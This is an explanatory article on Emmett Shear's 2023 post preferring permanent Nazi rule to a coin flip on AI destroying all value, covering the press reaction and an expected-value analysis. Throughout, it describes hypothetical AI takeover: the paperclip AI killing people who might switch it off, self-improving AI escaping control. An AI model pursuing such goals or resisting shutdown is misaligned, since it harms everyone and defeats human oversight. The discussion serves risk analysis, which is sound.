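# Emmett Shear's 2023 post preferring permanent Nazi rule to a coin flip on the end of all value

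## The June 2023 post and the poll it answered

In June 2023 Emmett Shear, a co-founder and former chief executive of the video-streaming company Twitch, posted a reply in a Twitter thread about a poll on the risks of artificial intelligence. Shear wrote, "The Nazis were very evil, but I'd rather the actual literal Nazis ..." The reply became widely known only in November 2023, when the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made Shear interim chief executive, a position Shear held for about three days.

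Shear used the Nazis as the worst rulers his readers were likely to think of. His claim was about the alternative, an even chance of "the end of all value", by which he meant an outcome after which nothing good exists or can exist, for humans or any other beings. He treated both options as disasters and judged the gamble to be worse.

Shear did not work in AI when he wrote the post. Henshall (2023) recounts in *Who Is Emmett Shear, OpenAI's New CEO?* that he went through the first class of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, where he and a childhood friend, Justin Kan, built a calendar application that they later sold for $250,000. In 2006 they and two partners strapped a camera to Kan's head and broadcast his life around the clock as Justin.tv. The site grew into a general platform for live video, and its video-game offshoot, Twitch, launched in 2011. Amazon bought Twitch for $970 million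 in 2014. Shear stayed on as chief executive until March 2023, about three months before the post.

The thread also depended on a slang term, "paperclipped", which means killed by a powerful AI pursuing a goal that has nothing to do with human welfare. The term comes from a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized, in which someone gives a very capable AI the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The AI doesn't hate people, but they might switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips, and their bodies and cities contain matter it could turn into paperclips. So it kills them and goes on converting whatever else it can reach. Paperclips are a deliberately silly goal, and the story ends with everyone dead and the universe full of something that is of no use to anyone.

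### The thread

Information about the poll comes from later descriptions, which do not quite agree. NBC News said it was aimed at people in AI. AIPressRoom's *OpenAI’s New CEO Posted Edgelord Tweets About Rape and Nazis*, a copy of a November 2023 article from the technology site Futurism, describes a choice between "someone evil taking over the world" and the destruction of all humanity by AI. Christopher Manning, a computer scientist who criticised the post that November, quoted one option as "50/50 everyone gets paperclipped & dies".

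Futurism's paraphrase and Manning's quotation describe different choices. In the paraphrase, AI is certain to destroy humanity, which is hardly a dilemma because most people would prefer a living world under a bad ruler to a dead one. In Manning's version, the choice is between rule by an evil person and a 50/50 chance that everyone dies. The AI option could then turn out well, so respondents have to decide how much risk of extinction they would accept to escape the tyrant. Manning's version is probably the accurate one, since it is a quotation and it explains why Shear wrote about a coin flip.

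Several details of the poll remain unknown, including its author, exact date, result and the full wording of its options. The missing wording affects how to read Shear's sentence. He wrote that the Nazis would rule "forever", a word that does not appear in Futurism's summary of the poll. The poll may have specified permanent rule, in which case Shear was repeating its terms. Or he may have added the word himself, which would make the option he preferred much worse than the one the poll offered. Manning's fragment also omits what happens if the coin lands favorably. Presumably people live on without the evil ruler, but respondents would have had to imagine for themselves how good that future would be.

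In his first comment in the thread, Shear complained that people were "not nearly scared enough" of being paperclipped. He seems to have thought that respondents willing to take the coin flip had failed to picture what losing it would involve.

Shear then made the remark about the Nazis, but it is uncertain who brought them up. Futurism's writer says Shear did, as "every terminally-online guy does" a few minutes into a thought experiment. The wording of the post suggests that another user did. "The Nazis were very evil, but" reads like an answer to someone who had already mentioned them, and "actual literal" sounds like a reply to another user's loose comparison. The press accounts don't include the message that prompted the post, so this is an inference from one sentence. If it is right, someone else offered the Nazis as a reason to choose the coin, and Shear accepted the example but said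 that even this did not change his answer.

Gizmodo's *Former OpenAI CEO* also quoted the post and connected it to an AI doom scenario. Neither it nor Futurism reports any follow-up from Shear in the thread.

### What Shear meant by "all value"

As Manning quotes it, the poll was about everyone dying, but Shear's reply was about the end of all value, which is a larger loss. A podcast interview with Shear explains the difference. The software investor Logan Bartlett released it on 16 June 2023 as The Logan Bartlett Show's *EP 69* (2023). Most of the interview, which runs well over two hours, is about Twitch, management and start-ups, but about 19 minutes near the end, under the heading "AI Concerns", cover the danger Shear saw.

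Shear told Bartlett that extinction was too small a description of the danger. In the passage Gizmodo quoted, he spoke of "the potential destruction of all value in the light cone". The light cone, a term from physics, here means the part of the universe that anything starting from Earth could ever reach or affect, given that nothing travels faster than light. Shear feared an AI that would spread beyond Earth. He said it would be a disaster for "any species caught in the wake of the explosion" and compared it to "a universe-destroying bomb".

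This is the paperclip story taken literally. If an AI wiped out humanity and then stopped, other intelligent life might still arise, or might already exist elsewhere, and good things could continue without us. An AI that kept turning matter into paperclips would prevent that too. So someone who took "paperclipped" in the poll to mean only human deaths was weighing a smaller loss than Shear was.

According to BGR's *OpenAI’s new CEO Emmett Shear* (2023), Shear worried that AI could begin designing further AI, with each round of improvement making the next one easier, until people had no hope of controlling the result. He called such intelligence "an intrinsically very dangerous thing". He argued that humans dominate the planet almost entirely because we are smarter than other species. "Intelligence is power", he said, and a machine with much more of it would have roughly the same advantage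 over us that we have over other animals. This analogy supports the claim that such a machine could destroy us, but Shear relied on someone else's argument about whether it would have goals that led it to do so.

That argument came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and writer who is among the best-known advocates of the view that advanced AI will kill everyone. "I buy his doom argument," Shear said in the fullest quotation, in 404 Media's *New OpenAI CEO Was a Character in a Harry Potter Fanfic*. "I buy the chain and the logic." The title refers to *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very long novel that Yudkowsky published in instalments between 2010 and 2015 to interest people in rational thinking. A Quidditch player named Emmett Shear falls off a broomstick in the novel. Shear described the cameo as a birthday gift, and said he had read the instalments as they came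 out and reread the book in 2022.

Shear was less certain of doom than Yudkowsky, who, as Shear put it, thinks "we're all doomed for sure". Shear estimated the probability of doom at between 5 and 50 per cent, and called the range his "bid-ask spread", a trading term for the gap between the highest price a buyer will offer and the lowest a seller will accept. That gap tends to widen when traders are unsure what something is worth, and Shear was admitting that he could not narrow his tenfold range.

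The top of that range matches the odds of the coin flip in the poll. Many respondents could treat the gamble as a puzzle, but for Shear it was the pessimistic end of an estimate about the real world, even if he considered the Nazi alternative purely hypothetical.

The figures people gave in these conversations were imprecise, however. Bartlett mentioned Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher known for publishing such estimates, and put his at about 25 to 50 per cent, according to AIPressRoom's *OpenAI’s New CEO Said Something Terrifying a Few Months Ago*, a copy of a second Futurism article. BGR cites a written estimate by Christiano of 22 per cent for an AI takeover. A takeover might not kill everyone, and even the death of everyone on Earth might not end all value in the light cone. "Doom" covered all of these outcomes, so Shear's 5 to 50 per cent is best read as a rough figure for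 things going terribly wrong, not a measured probability of the exact outcome in the post. When Bartlett added that most AI researchers seemed to give some percentage, Shear answered that this "should cause you to shit your pants".

Shear shared part of the interview on Twitter and wrote that it "more or less captures my high level beliefs" about AI and its dangers.

### A doomer in favour of technology

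Shear's other posts from 2023, which VICE collected that November, suggest that he favored most technology, though the June post could give the impression that he was hostile to it or resigned to the worst. In August a user dismissed "doomerism", the belief that sufficiently powerful AI could destroy humanity, as primitive. Shear accepted the label "doomer" but disputed that it made him primitive. He replied that he was "basically e/acc on literally everything" except the attempt to build AGI.

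AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI about as capable as a human across most mental tasks. E/acc stands for effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology, including AI, developed as fast as possible. Shear used the movement's name to say how much of its enthusiasm he shared, but he did not like the movement itself. On 19 April he had said that it "rejects reality" and accused its followers of taking the most convenient and self-enriching course whatever the consequences. He described AGI as "a pit trap with spikes" to steer around on the way to somewhere good. In July he called himself a techno-optimist who also thought human-level AI might be catastrophic, and saw no conflict between the two. The Bartlett interview also pairs these subjects, with a segment headed "Being a techno optimist" directly after the one on AI.

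Shear's optimism helps explain how strongly he felt about the coin flip. AGI aside, he expected a great deal from the future, so the end of all value would be a greater loss in his eyes than to someone who expected little.

In September Shear said he favoured slowing AI development over pausing it. If development was then moving at a speed of 10, he said, a pause would mean 0, and he thought the aim should be 1 or 2. Taken at face value, that is a cut of 80 to 90 per cent, which would have been a drastic change for any company at the front of the field. His earlier praise for Meta is consistent with this view. In June, the month of the Nazi post, he called Meta "in many ways, the only company taking AI safety truly seriously", on the ground that it was not making the most advanced models and was staying within established bounds of safety.

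By 18 November, Shear had drawn up a chart of what the labels meant to him. A "doomer" wanted to slow research that makes AI more capable, while a "safetyist" wanted regulation to require safety and guard against bias. He had called himself both that year. Someone could be either, as he defined them, without opposing AI as such or preferring the Nazis to the coin flip, as he had in the poll.

### Reception in June

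NBC News reported that Shear's posts had drawn little attention before November, and no known criticism of this one was published in June. In November, VentureBeat described the posts as a few months old and recently resurfaced, and cited no earlier objection to them.

Shear's circumstances probably account for much of the silence. He was a former executive between jobs, answering a hypothetical question deep in a thread, where a reply usually reaches fewer people than a separate post. Those who did see it had come for a poll about being paperclipped, so they probably knew the slang and took the exercise as he did. Their silence is weak evidence of whether they agreed with him.

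His spoken remarks were received in much the same way. The Logan Bartlett Show presented its episode as behind-the-scenes stories about Twitch, and what Shear was "most scared about when it comes to AI" appeared only in the last sentence of the episode notes. The clip in which he accepted Yudkowsky's argument was also described as "resurfaced" when AIPressRoom carried Futurism's story about it in November.

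## The post's return when Shear became OpenAI's interim chief executive

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying it no longer had confidence in his ability to lead. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, filled in over the weekend while Altman and the board discussed his return. The talks failed, and on Sunday night Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and the board member who had led the effort to remove Altman, told staff that Emmett Shear would take over. Axios' *OpenAI board names a new interim CEO* (2023) noted that Shear was OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. Altman was to lead a new research unit at Microsoft, OpenAI's partner and largest backer.

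Shear was not the board's first choice. According to Gizmodo, Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub, and Alex Wang, a co-founder of the data company Scale AI, had reportedly turned the job down. On Monday morning most of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. Murati signed it, and so did Sutskever, who had changed sides. Soon more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed.

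Late on Tuesday 21 November, the two sides agreed in principle that Altman would return under a new board. Gizmodo put Shear's time in charge at 55 hours and 32 minutes. Shear wrote of "~72 very intense hours of work". Gizmodo took this as rounding up, but he may have been counting work he did before the announcement.

### How the post spread

Reporters had a lot of Shear's posts to search. He had posted more than 10,000 times in the previous year, mostly in reply to other people, according to *New OpenAI CEO Emmett Shear has a freewheeling approach to social media*, NBC News Clone's copy of an NBC News article. His profile described him as "super opinionated" until a few hours before the appointment, and he had never weeded out his old replies, though a candidate for a large company's top job might have. His following doubled to almost 74,000 after he announced the new role.

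*We Sure Are Learning A Lot About Twitch’s Former CEO*, an article on the games site Aftermath, described "a deluge of mainstream interest" in Shear, whom even many gamers had barely known. It noted that publications were rushing to go through his posts and asked what those posts could show about how he would run OpenAI. An update soon added at the top said that Shear was already out.

This kind of search took the remark about the Nazis out of context. Shear had written it in answer to a poll, for people who were already reading about paperclips and coin flips. In November most readers saw it in a list of odd things the new chief executive had said, next to unrelated posts about sex and about Microsoft. VentureBeat introduced its selection by saying that Shear "gleefully wades into" fringe conversations about rape fantasies and Nazis. Nothing in that description indicated that the conversation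 about Nazis was about AI.

### What the critics objected to

The most common complaint was about the board's vetting of Shear. Chris Stokel-Walker, a British technology journalist, wrote that the board seemed to have "skipped or sped up due diligence" on him. VentureBeat asked whether anyone had vetted him properly, and said the old posts raised doubts about his judgment just as he was starting the job. NBC News reported similar doubts among technologists and commentators.

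A critic could make this complaint without thinking Shear was wrong. A chief executive speaks for a company, and a board would want to know beforehand that a candidate had publicly posted a sentence beginning "The Nazis were very evil, but". Gizmodo took the point furthest, calling "a basic sweep-and-delete approach" to an incoming executive's timeline essential. Deleting the post would have met that objection entirely without changing Shear's opinion.

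The board may also have known Shear's opinions and liked them. Gizmodo had no doubt that the directors chose him because he was a doomer, and the Futurism article that AIPressRoom copied said that, on paper, he was the sort of AI-anxious leader they would want. Neither cites a director saying so, and the refusals by Friedman and Wang suggest that the board was running out of options by Sunday. But several directors wanted OpenAI to move more cautiously. If they had read the post, its wording might have alarmed them more than the fear behind it.

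Christopher Manning, the Stanford computer scientist who had quoted the poll's coin-flip option, objected to the fear behind the post. He refused to support Shear, or a board that believed in what he called "EA-infused fantasy lands". EA is effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. Part of the movement treats preventing human extinction as a leading priority, and critics blamed its influence on the board for Altman's dismissal. Manning knew the terms of the gamble when he objected, so he had not mistaken the post for praise of the Nazis. His phrase suggests that he thought the scenario too far from reality to guide anyone running an AI company.

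Vinod Khosla also rejected the fear, and he had money at stake because his firm was OpenAI's first venture capital backer. VentureBeat reported that he had begun a social media campaign calling for Shear to resign. The subheading of his opinion article, *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, blamed "misplaced concern about existential risk" for holding back human potential. Existential risk is the risk of an event that destroys humanity's long-term prospects, either by killing everyone or by trapping the survivors in a permanently bad state. Khosla would have had reason to oppose Shear even without the June post, since Shear's fear of AI and his wish to slow it were already public. The post was easy to use against Shear, but VentureBeat did not report that Khosla based his campaign on it.

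Accelerationist (e/acc) accounts attacked Shear as a "decel", short for decelerationist, someone who would slow AI down. The label fairly described his stated policy, since he had proposed a sharp slowdown in September. They objected to that proposal, and someone could reject it while agreeing with Shear about the coin flip, or accept it while finding his remark about the Nazis grotesque.

Shear's statement announcing his appointment had given his opponents some reason to expect less drastic action from him in office. In it he called OpenAI one of the most important companies in existence and wrote that he would not have taken the job without the board's support for commercializing its models. He also criticized the board that had just hired him, writing that the process and communications around Altman's removal had been "handled very badly".

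### The sentence and its paraphrases

Shear's original sentence condemned the Nazis, specified that their rule would be permanent, put the odds of the alternative at one in two, and described the loss as the end of all value. Reports usually left out at least one of these details, each of which affected the sentence's meaning.

NBC News Clone has the fullest version. It quotes the whole sentence, says it appeared in the replies to a poll, explains the slang, and describes Shear as talking to people who were framing thought experiments. It does not give the poll's options, so readers could not tell where the coin flip came from.

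Gizmodo quoted most of the sentence but left out the first clause, "The Nazis were very evil", which was the only place where Shear said what he thought of the Nazis. The quoted words were accurate, and Gizmodo added that they referred to an AI doom scenario.

Futurism described the post differently in two articles. The first quoted the complete sentence but omitted the coin flip when describing the poll. The first article's headline called the posts "edgelord tweets" (an edgelord is someone who says shocking things online for effect). The second article, which AIPressRoom copied, said Shear preferred a Nazi takeover to "particularly risky AI".

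That second paraphrase changes the claim most. "Particularly risky AI" could describe a system with a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, or one that might put many people out of work. Preferring Nazi rule to either of those would be monstrous. Shear had compared it with even odds of losing everything good, which is a different question, though people can reasonably reject his answer to that too.

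Several outlets covered Shear's posts that week but focused on other material. Taylor's (2023) Fortune article, *OpenAI’s new CEO once labeled himself ‘super opinionated’*, led with a post in which Shear likened working for Microsoft to selling his soul, an awkward comparison for the head of a company that depended on Microsoft's money and computers. Bloomberg's report, which the South China Morning Post ran as *OpenAI’s new ‘super opinionated’ CEO*, began with the same post and warned that his apparent lack of a filter could create problems. It illustrated his fear of AI with the podcast remark about a "universe-destroying bomb". VICE focused on what he had written about AI policy, including his break with the accelerationists.

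Readers of those stories could therefore learn, without seeing the Nazi post, that the new chief executive considered AI extremely dangerous. VICE's selection was also the most useful guide to what Shear might do at OpenAI, because it dealt with how fast he thought companies should develop the technology. In his answer to the poll, he proposed no policy and said that a 50 per cent risk of losing everything was too high. Many people who wanted faster development would have agreed, since they generally thought the real risk was far smaller.

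### Defenders

Named defenders of the sentence are hard to find. That week's press stories quote or name several critics but quote no defenders. People who shared Shear's worries about AI had a more pressing argument, over whether the board had been right to dismiss Altman and who should control the company afterwards, and defending an old reply about Nazis would have helped neither side.

Futurism's article with the "edgelord" headline was the closest the coverage came to defending Shear. Its writer said they did not believe Shear thought "that Nazis are good", but objected that the post was "a horrible look" for the head of a leading AI company and wondered what he said in private if he was willing to say this in public. The article did not examine Shear's comparison itself.

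Shear did not defend himself either, and VentureBeat noted that he had not addressed the posts since taking over. On the Monday he wrote that AI safety was "important", an uncontroversial statement of his concerns. To explain the June reply, he would first have had to explain the poll, the slang and the difference between human extinction and the end of all value, in a week when most of his staff were threatening to resign. Staying silent was probably sensible, but it left the paraphrases uncorrected.

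### Whether the post affected events

The causes of the staff revolt were in place before the press found the post. Employees wanted Altman back, the board had not explained his dismissal to their satisfaction, and Microsoft's offer gave them somewhere else to work. Gizmodo reported that employees responded to the announcement of Shear's appointment on the company's Slack with an emoji meaning "fuck you". They were reacting to the news that Altman was not returning, and would have responded the same way to almost any outsider.

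The employees' letter demanded the board's resignation and the reinstatement of Altman and of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who had left with him. Shear could not have met either demand by apologising for a post. A chief executive with a spotless record would not have satisfied the employees either, as Murati's case shows. They had no complaint about her posts, and she signed the letter herself.

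A smaller effect is harder to rule out. Shear needed the trust of people who had not chosen him, and the stories about his account gave them another reason to withhold it. The stories may also have helped Khosla and other critics present his appointment as further evidence that the board was careless. But the board was already losing, as more than nine in ten employees had threatened to leave. Without them, the company would have been worth little to its investors and could have done little to advance its founding mission. Accounts of the settlement focus on that threat and on who would sit on the new board, and none describes the Nazi post as a factor.

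Shear's part in the settlement is disputed. Bloomberg reported that he threatened to quit unless the board told him why it had dismissed Altman, which put pressure on directors who were already on their second interim chief executive. Segan, in *Emmett Shear on AI’s culture wars*, an interview published on the website of the financial company Mercury, credits him with negotiating Altman's return within 72 hours and says that the move won widespread praise. Gizmodo questioned what he had done to call himself "part of the solution". *AISN #27*, a newsletter from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, describes four days of politics and negotiation, which began before Shear arrived. He seems to have helped along a settlement that the employees' threat had made likely.

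In his farewell post, quoted in Fortune (2023), Shear wrote that he had not been sure of the right path when he joined OpenAI, and that Altman's return was the one that "maximized safety alongside doing right by all stakeholders". The accelerationists had feared that a man with Shear's opinions would cripple the company, but he welcomed back a chief executive who wanted to build and sell AI quickly. Altman replied "lol love you Emmett" to one of Shear's posts the next day.

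### Shear since November 2023

Shear has made no known public comment on the sentence since he left OpenAI, and the post is not known to have drawn as much attention again as it did that week. Both remained true around the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, which renewed interest in the company's history. Shear had been important to the news for about three days, and after that there was much less reason to quote him.

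Shear continued to talk about the danger of AI. In the Mercury interviews, from December 2023, he put the chance of misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with what people want, at between 1 and 50 per cent. On the podcast in June he had put the chance of doom at 5 to 50 per cent. The two ranges may not measure the same thing, because an AI could be misaligned without destroying anything on a cosmic scale. Within a few months of the post he had softened somewhat on policy, and was less interested in slowing development at that stage than he had been in September, but he still allowed that the odds might be as bad as those of the coin flip.

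Shear discussed AI again in a 2024 interview for *Clearer Thinking*, a podcast by the mathematician Spencer Greenberg. In 2025 he introduced Softmax, a research company he had co-founded to study what it calls "organic alignment". His model is the way cells cooperate in a body or people in a group, where each member comes to care about the whole it belongs to. Softmax's researchers study how AI agents in simulated environments might learn to cooperate in this way. The field usually aims instead to make an AI follow human instructions or a fixed set of values, a kind of control that Shear considers a poor foundation.

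## Does expected value support the preference?

Shear's sentence compares a certain outcome with a gamble. The usual tool for such comparisons is expected value, the average worth of a gamble's outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Shear is not known to have published a calculation, and the November coverage quoted nobody who did one. Philosophers and economists have compared permanent tyranny with extinction in some detail, but they were writing about the general problem, not his post.

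### The basic sum

Let the end of all value be worth 0, because nothing good or bad comes after it. Let a good future be worth G and permanent Nazi rule N. The coin flip gives even chances of G and 0, so its expected value is G/2. Expected value therefore supports the preference only if N is greater than G/2, meaning that permanent Nazi rule would have to be more than half as good as a good future.

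Few people would value permanent Nazi rule (N) at more than half as much as a good future (G). If G is 100 and N is 10, the coin flip has an expected value of 50, compared with 10 for Nazi rule. The scale is arbitrary, but a tenth of G is generous for an eternity under a government that murdered millions of people in twelve years.

The milder belief that extinction is worse than tyranny doesn't justify refusing the coin flip, which has a 50 per cent chance of avoiding both. It implies only that N is greater than 0, which is enough to choose Nazi rule over certain extinction. Futurism described the poll as offering that choice.

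More generally, if the chance of losing everything is p, the gamble is worth (1 − p)G, and Nazi rule is better only when p is greater than 1 − N/G. With N at 10 and G at 100, that means a risk above 90 per cent. At 5 per cent, the bottom of Shear's range for AI doom, Nazi rule would be better only if it were worth more than 95, so even a reader who shared his preference on a coin flip would have little reason to extend it to the lower part of that range.

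### Other life in the light cone

Shear could reply that this sum leaves out the other species he mentioned in the podcast remarks that Gizmodo quoted. He used the phrase "all value" in both the post and those remarks, so this is the defense most likely to be his own, although he wasn't defending the post on the podcast.

If the AI would destroy the value elsewhere (A) but the Nazis would leave it alone, Nazi rule is worth N + A. The coin flip is worth (G + A)/2, because A survives only if the coin lands well. Nazi rule has the higher expected value when A is greater than G − 2N, which is 80 with the figures above. If A is 100, so that other life is worth as much as a good human future, Nazi rule is worth 110 and the coin flip is worth 100.

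Nobody knows whether there is any other life to protect. If the chance is one in ten, that life would have to be worth more than 800 for A to average more than 80. This isn't absurd, because ours could be one civilisation among many. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, puts the number of star systems within reach at roughly 10²².

The assumption about the Nazis is shakier. Shear had them taking over "the world", which may mean only Earth, but permanent rulers would probably leave it eventually, and their record with people they considered inferior suggests they would treat other species badly. If they destroyed a quarter of A, the threshold would double to 160. If they destroyed half or more, no amount of value elsewhere could justify the preference, because the coin would preserve at least as much of A on average.

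### Aversion to risk

Expected value treats a 50% chance of 100 units of value as equal to a certain 50. Most people are more cautious than that with their own lives. *Beyond Existential Risk* reports from straw polls that people generally refuse a 50/50 chance of death in exchange for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences. Shear's coin flip has the same odds, but the safe option in the polls is an ordinary life rather than permanent Nazi rule, and people may refuse simply because they don't want to die.

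Taking the square root of each outcome's value is one way to build in caution. A good future worth 100 then counts as 10 and the coin flip as 5, so Nazi rule ranks higher only if N is more than 25. That is half the original threshold, but if N is 10, Nazi rule still ranks below the coin flip, at about 3.2. With a cube root it is still slightly behind, at 2.15 against 2.32. A fourth root puts it ahead, but also implies preferring a certain 7 to an even chance of 100 or nothing.

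Combining caution with concern for other life makes the preference much easier to justify. When the sum includes both the square root and A, A has to exceed only 20 instead of 80. Although this argument no longer relies on expected value alone, it is probably the most plausible case for Shear's preference, because it needs some value elsewhere and some reluctance to bet everything, but not an extreme amount of either.

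Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a leading donor to effective altruism, rejected this kind of caution. In *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* (2022), an episode of Conversations with Tyler recorded 17 months before Shear's post, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him whether a utilitarian should be neutral about risks to social welfare. Bankman-Fried said he felt very strongly that the answer was yes. Cowen then proposed a game with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 per cent chance that everything disappears, and asked whether he would keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried accepted on the condition that the second Earth was somewhere people would not have colonised anyway, because otherwise it might not double the value.

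One round is worth 1.02 Earths on average, so a risk-neutral player accepts. Ten rounds are worth about 1.22 Earths on average, but the player has roughly a 1-in-840 chance of ending up with 1,024 Earths and will otherwise have none. Cowen compared the game to the St Petersburg paradox, in which a bet has unlimited expected value but few people would pay much to make it, and suggested that the game led to nonexistence. Bankman-Fried answered that it might lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

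Bankman-Fried was willing to risk the present world for an average gain of 2 per cent, while Shear would not risk a Nazi world for an average gain that is fivefold when N is 10. Christopher Manning had blamed thinking like Shear's on effective altruism, but Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's best-known donors, approached such gambles in nearly the opposite way.

After FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, Rob Wiblin, who had interviewed Bankman-Fried for the careers charity 80,000 Hours (2022), recorded a new introduction to the episode and published clarifications of his own views on risk aversion. The company's failure cannot settle how to value a gamble with the world, though it did make Bankman-Fried's attitude look reckless.

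### If the regime could fall

The Nazi option would be worth much more if the regime might end. If the regime has a chance r of collapsing early enough to leave a good future open, the option is worth N + r(G − N). With N at 10, that is more than the coin flip is worth once r is above about 44 per cent. History gives mild support to the idea that such a regime might collapse. In a 2005 post on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan noted that Hitler's Thousand-Year Reich lasted less than thirteen years, and asked whether totalitarian regimes are short-lived by nature or had merely been unlucky.

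According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Caplan answers that past regimes ended through military defeat or through successors who relaxed their grip, partly because people could see that life was better in freer countries. A world government would have no foreign enemies and no freer neighbours. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds a method of control that Hitler lacked. A regime could store a copy of a perfectly loyal AI and keep replacing its workforce with fresh copies, so that its workforce always stayed loyal.

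In a later post on Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. 80,000 Hours considers truly perpetual totalitarianism much less likely. To estimate the loss from extinction, the philosopher Michael Huemer (2020) assumed that humanity might otherwise last a million years, with 100 trillion lives still to come. Even a thousand-year Reich would take up only a tenth of one per cent of that time, and if a good future followed, the whole would be worth nearly as much as G.

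Shear wrote "forever", which rules out the regime eventually falling. Readers who agree with him but assume it would fall are accepting a milder claim than the one he made. Permanence also means that all 100 trillion people in Huemer's figure would be born under Nazi rule.

### What the coin could win

A lucky flip might lead to ordinary history, with its wars and other dangers, rather than to a good future. If the expected value of that future is U, the coin is worth U/2. If U is 40, the coin is worth 20, which is still twice N. Nazi rule has the higher expected value only if U is below 20.

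Some recent work does put the value of the ordinary future very low. In *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) puts humanity's chance of surviving this century above 80 per cent, but expects a surviving future to be less than 10 per cent as good as the best feasible one. Taking 80 and 10 as exact figures, he calculates that removing all risk of catastrophe would gain only 2 per cent of the best future's value, because the futures saved would be only a tenth as good as the best. Making the surviving futures as good as possible would gain 72 per cent.

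MacAskill's estimate helps Shear less than it might seem to. If the best feasible future scores 100 and an ordinary one scores 10, Nazi rule scores 10 only if it is as good as ordinary history. If it is a tenth as good, the coin flip has five times its expected value, the same ratio as before. A low score also doesn't mean that life is bleak. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* includes a warning that our own world, even with all its harm removed, might achieve only a tiny fraction of a great future's value.

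Permanence gives the Nazi option one advantage. A regime that lasts forever never goes extinct, whereas people who win the coin flip still have to survive everything that comes later. If their chance of surviving is 80 per cent, the coin flip's expected value falls from 50 to 40, which is still four times N.

The value of losing the flip is also debatable. Shear set it at zero, which is reasonable if the AI only makes paperclips. But an AI that replaced humanity might have experiences, curiosity and company of its own kind, and someone could value its civilisation while regarding the killing as an atrocity. If that civilisation were worth 20, the expected value of the flip would rise from 50 to 60. People who expect an AI takeover to look like this have less reason than Shear to fear the flip.

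### Tyranny as an existential catastrophe

Nick Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe, which is the standard one, covers permanent global tyranny as well as extinction. His rule of thumb, Maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Permanent Nazi rule has no chance of an OK outcome and the coin flip has a 50 per cent chance, so Maxipok favours the coin flip.

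Maxipok would also favour the coin at a 99 per cent risk of losing everything, because it ignores how much worse one catastrophe is than another. *Beyond Existential Risk* criticises the rule for also ignoring differences in value among futures that avoid catastrophe. In its example, a strong world government would remove a 1 per cent risk of extinction but make the future 5 per cent worse, largely through authoritarian control. Maxipok recommends the government, although the future's expected value is 95 with it and 99 without it. On expected value, removing Shear's 50 per cent risk would justify giving up at most half of the future's value. In the forum discussion of *Against Maxipok*, a commenter replied that the rule may be a valuable heuristic even if its strong form is false. With N at 10, Maxipok gives the same answer as expected value.

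The philosopher Toby Ord calls a future like the one Shear described an "enforced dystopia". In a passage from *The Precipice* (2020) quoted by 80,000 Hours, he cites the regimes of Hitler and Stalin as "a proof of principle", though he doubts that either had the means to last. Ord counts such a dystopia as an existential catastrophe if it closes off almost all of humanity's potential, even if escape isn't strictly impossible. He calls it "a dark age" if the chances of a good future remain once it ends.

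Tyranny and extinction can differ in value even if they are classed together. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that a permanent dictator's world could be anything from maximally bad to maximally good, depending on what the dictator wanted. Shear specifies "actual literal Nazis," which narrows that range a great deal. It also excludes a future in which the regime's values drift until life under it is pleasant, because Nazis would no longer be in charge.

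Caplan (2008) wrote in *The totalitarian threat* that "perhaps an eternity of totalitarianism would be worse than extinction". His account of the twentieth century gives some grounds for this. Totalitarian and similarly brutal governments killed more than 100 million civilians, and he argues that they needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power and used the rest mainly to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants. If he is right, a regime with no rivals left would not become mild just because its power was secure.

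If Caplan's "perhaps" is correct, N is below 0. Caution then can't justify the preference, because both outcomes of the coin flip are better than Nazi rule. Value elsewhere still could, but more of it would be needed. If N is −50, for example, A has to exceed 200.

N can easily be negative under suffering-focused ethics, a family of views that give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness. Suppose that an N of 10 consists of 30 units of happiness minus 20 of suffering. If suffering counts for more than 1.5 times as much as happiness, N becomes negative. MacAskill, who is mainly interested in making good futures better, estimates that bads such as suffering deserve about 4 to 10 times the weight of goods. At a weight of 4, N is −50. *Beyond Existential Risk* also argues that there is no limit to how bad a future can be, since a hell with ten times as many inhabitants seems about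 ten times as bad. A Nazi empire with a negative N would therefore get worse as it spread.

### The regime's victims

Some readers would object to doing this calculation at all. Estimating N requires weighing the happiness of people who prosper under the regime against the murder of its victims. On many moral views, it is wrong to trade the victims' lives for other people's happiness, however great that happiness is. The press coverage did not develop this objection, but the objection may explain some of the disgust at the post.

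The two options also distribute the harm differently. The coin flip exposes everyone to the same risk. Under Nazi rule, Jews, Roma, disabled people and others would face persecution or death, while people the regime favoured might live fairly well. Someone the Nazis meant to kill would have an even chance of surviving the coin flip but almost no chance under Nazi rule, so it is easier to prefer Nazi rule if one expects to be spared.

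A consequentialist, who judges choices only by their results, would reply that the coin flip doesn't protect the victims either. It gives them an even chance of dying along with everyone else and, in Shear's version, every other species in reach. Refusing to compare the outcomes would not save any of them. This is a fair answer to someone who refuses the comparison, but a weaker one to the complaint about who bears the harm. It also supports Shear only if Nazi rule comes out better in the calculation. With N at 10 and no value elsewhere, a risk-neutral consequentialist would also choose the coin flip.

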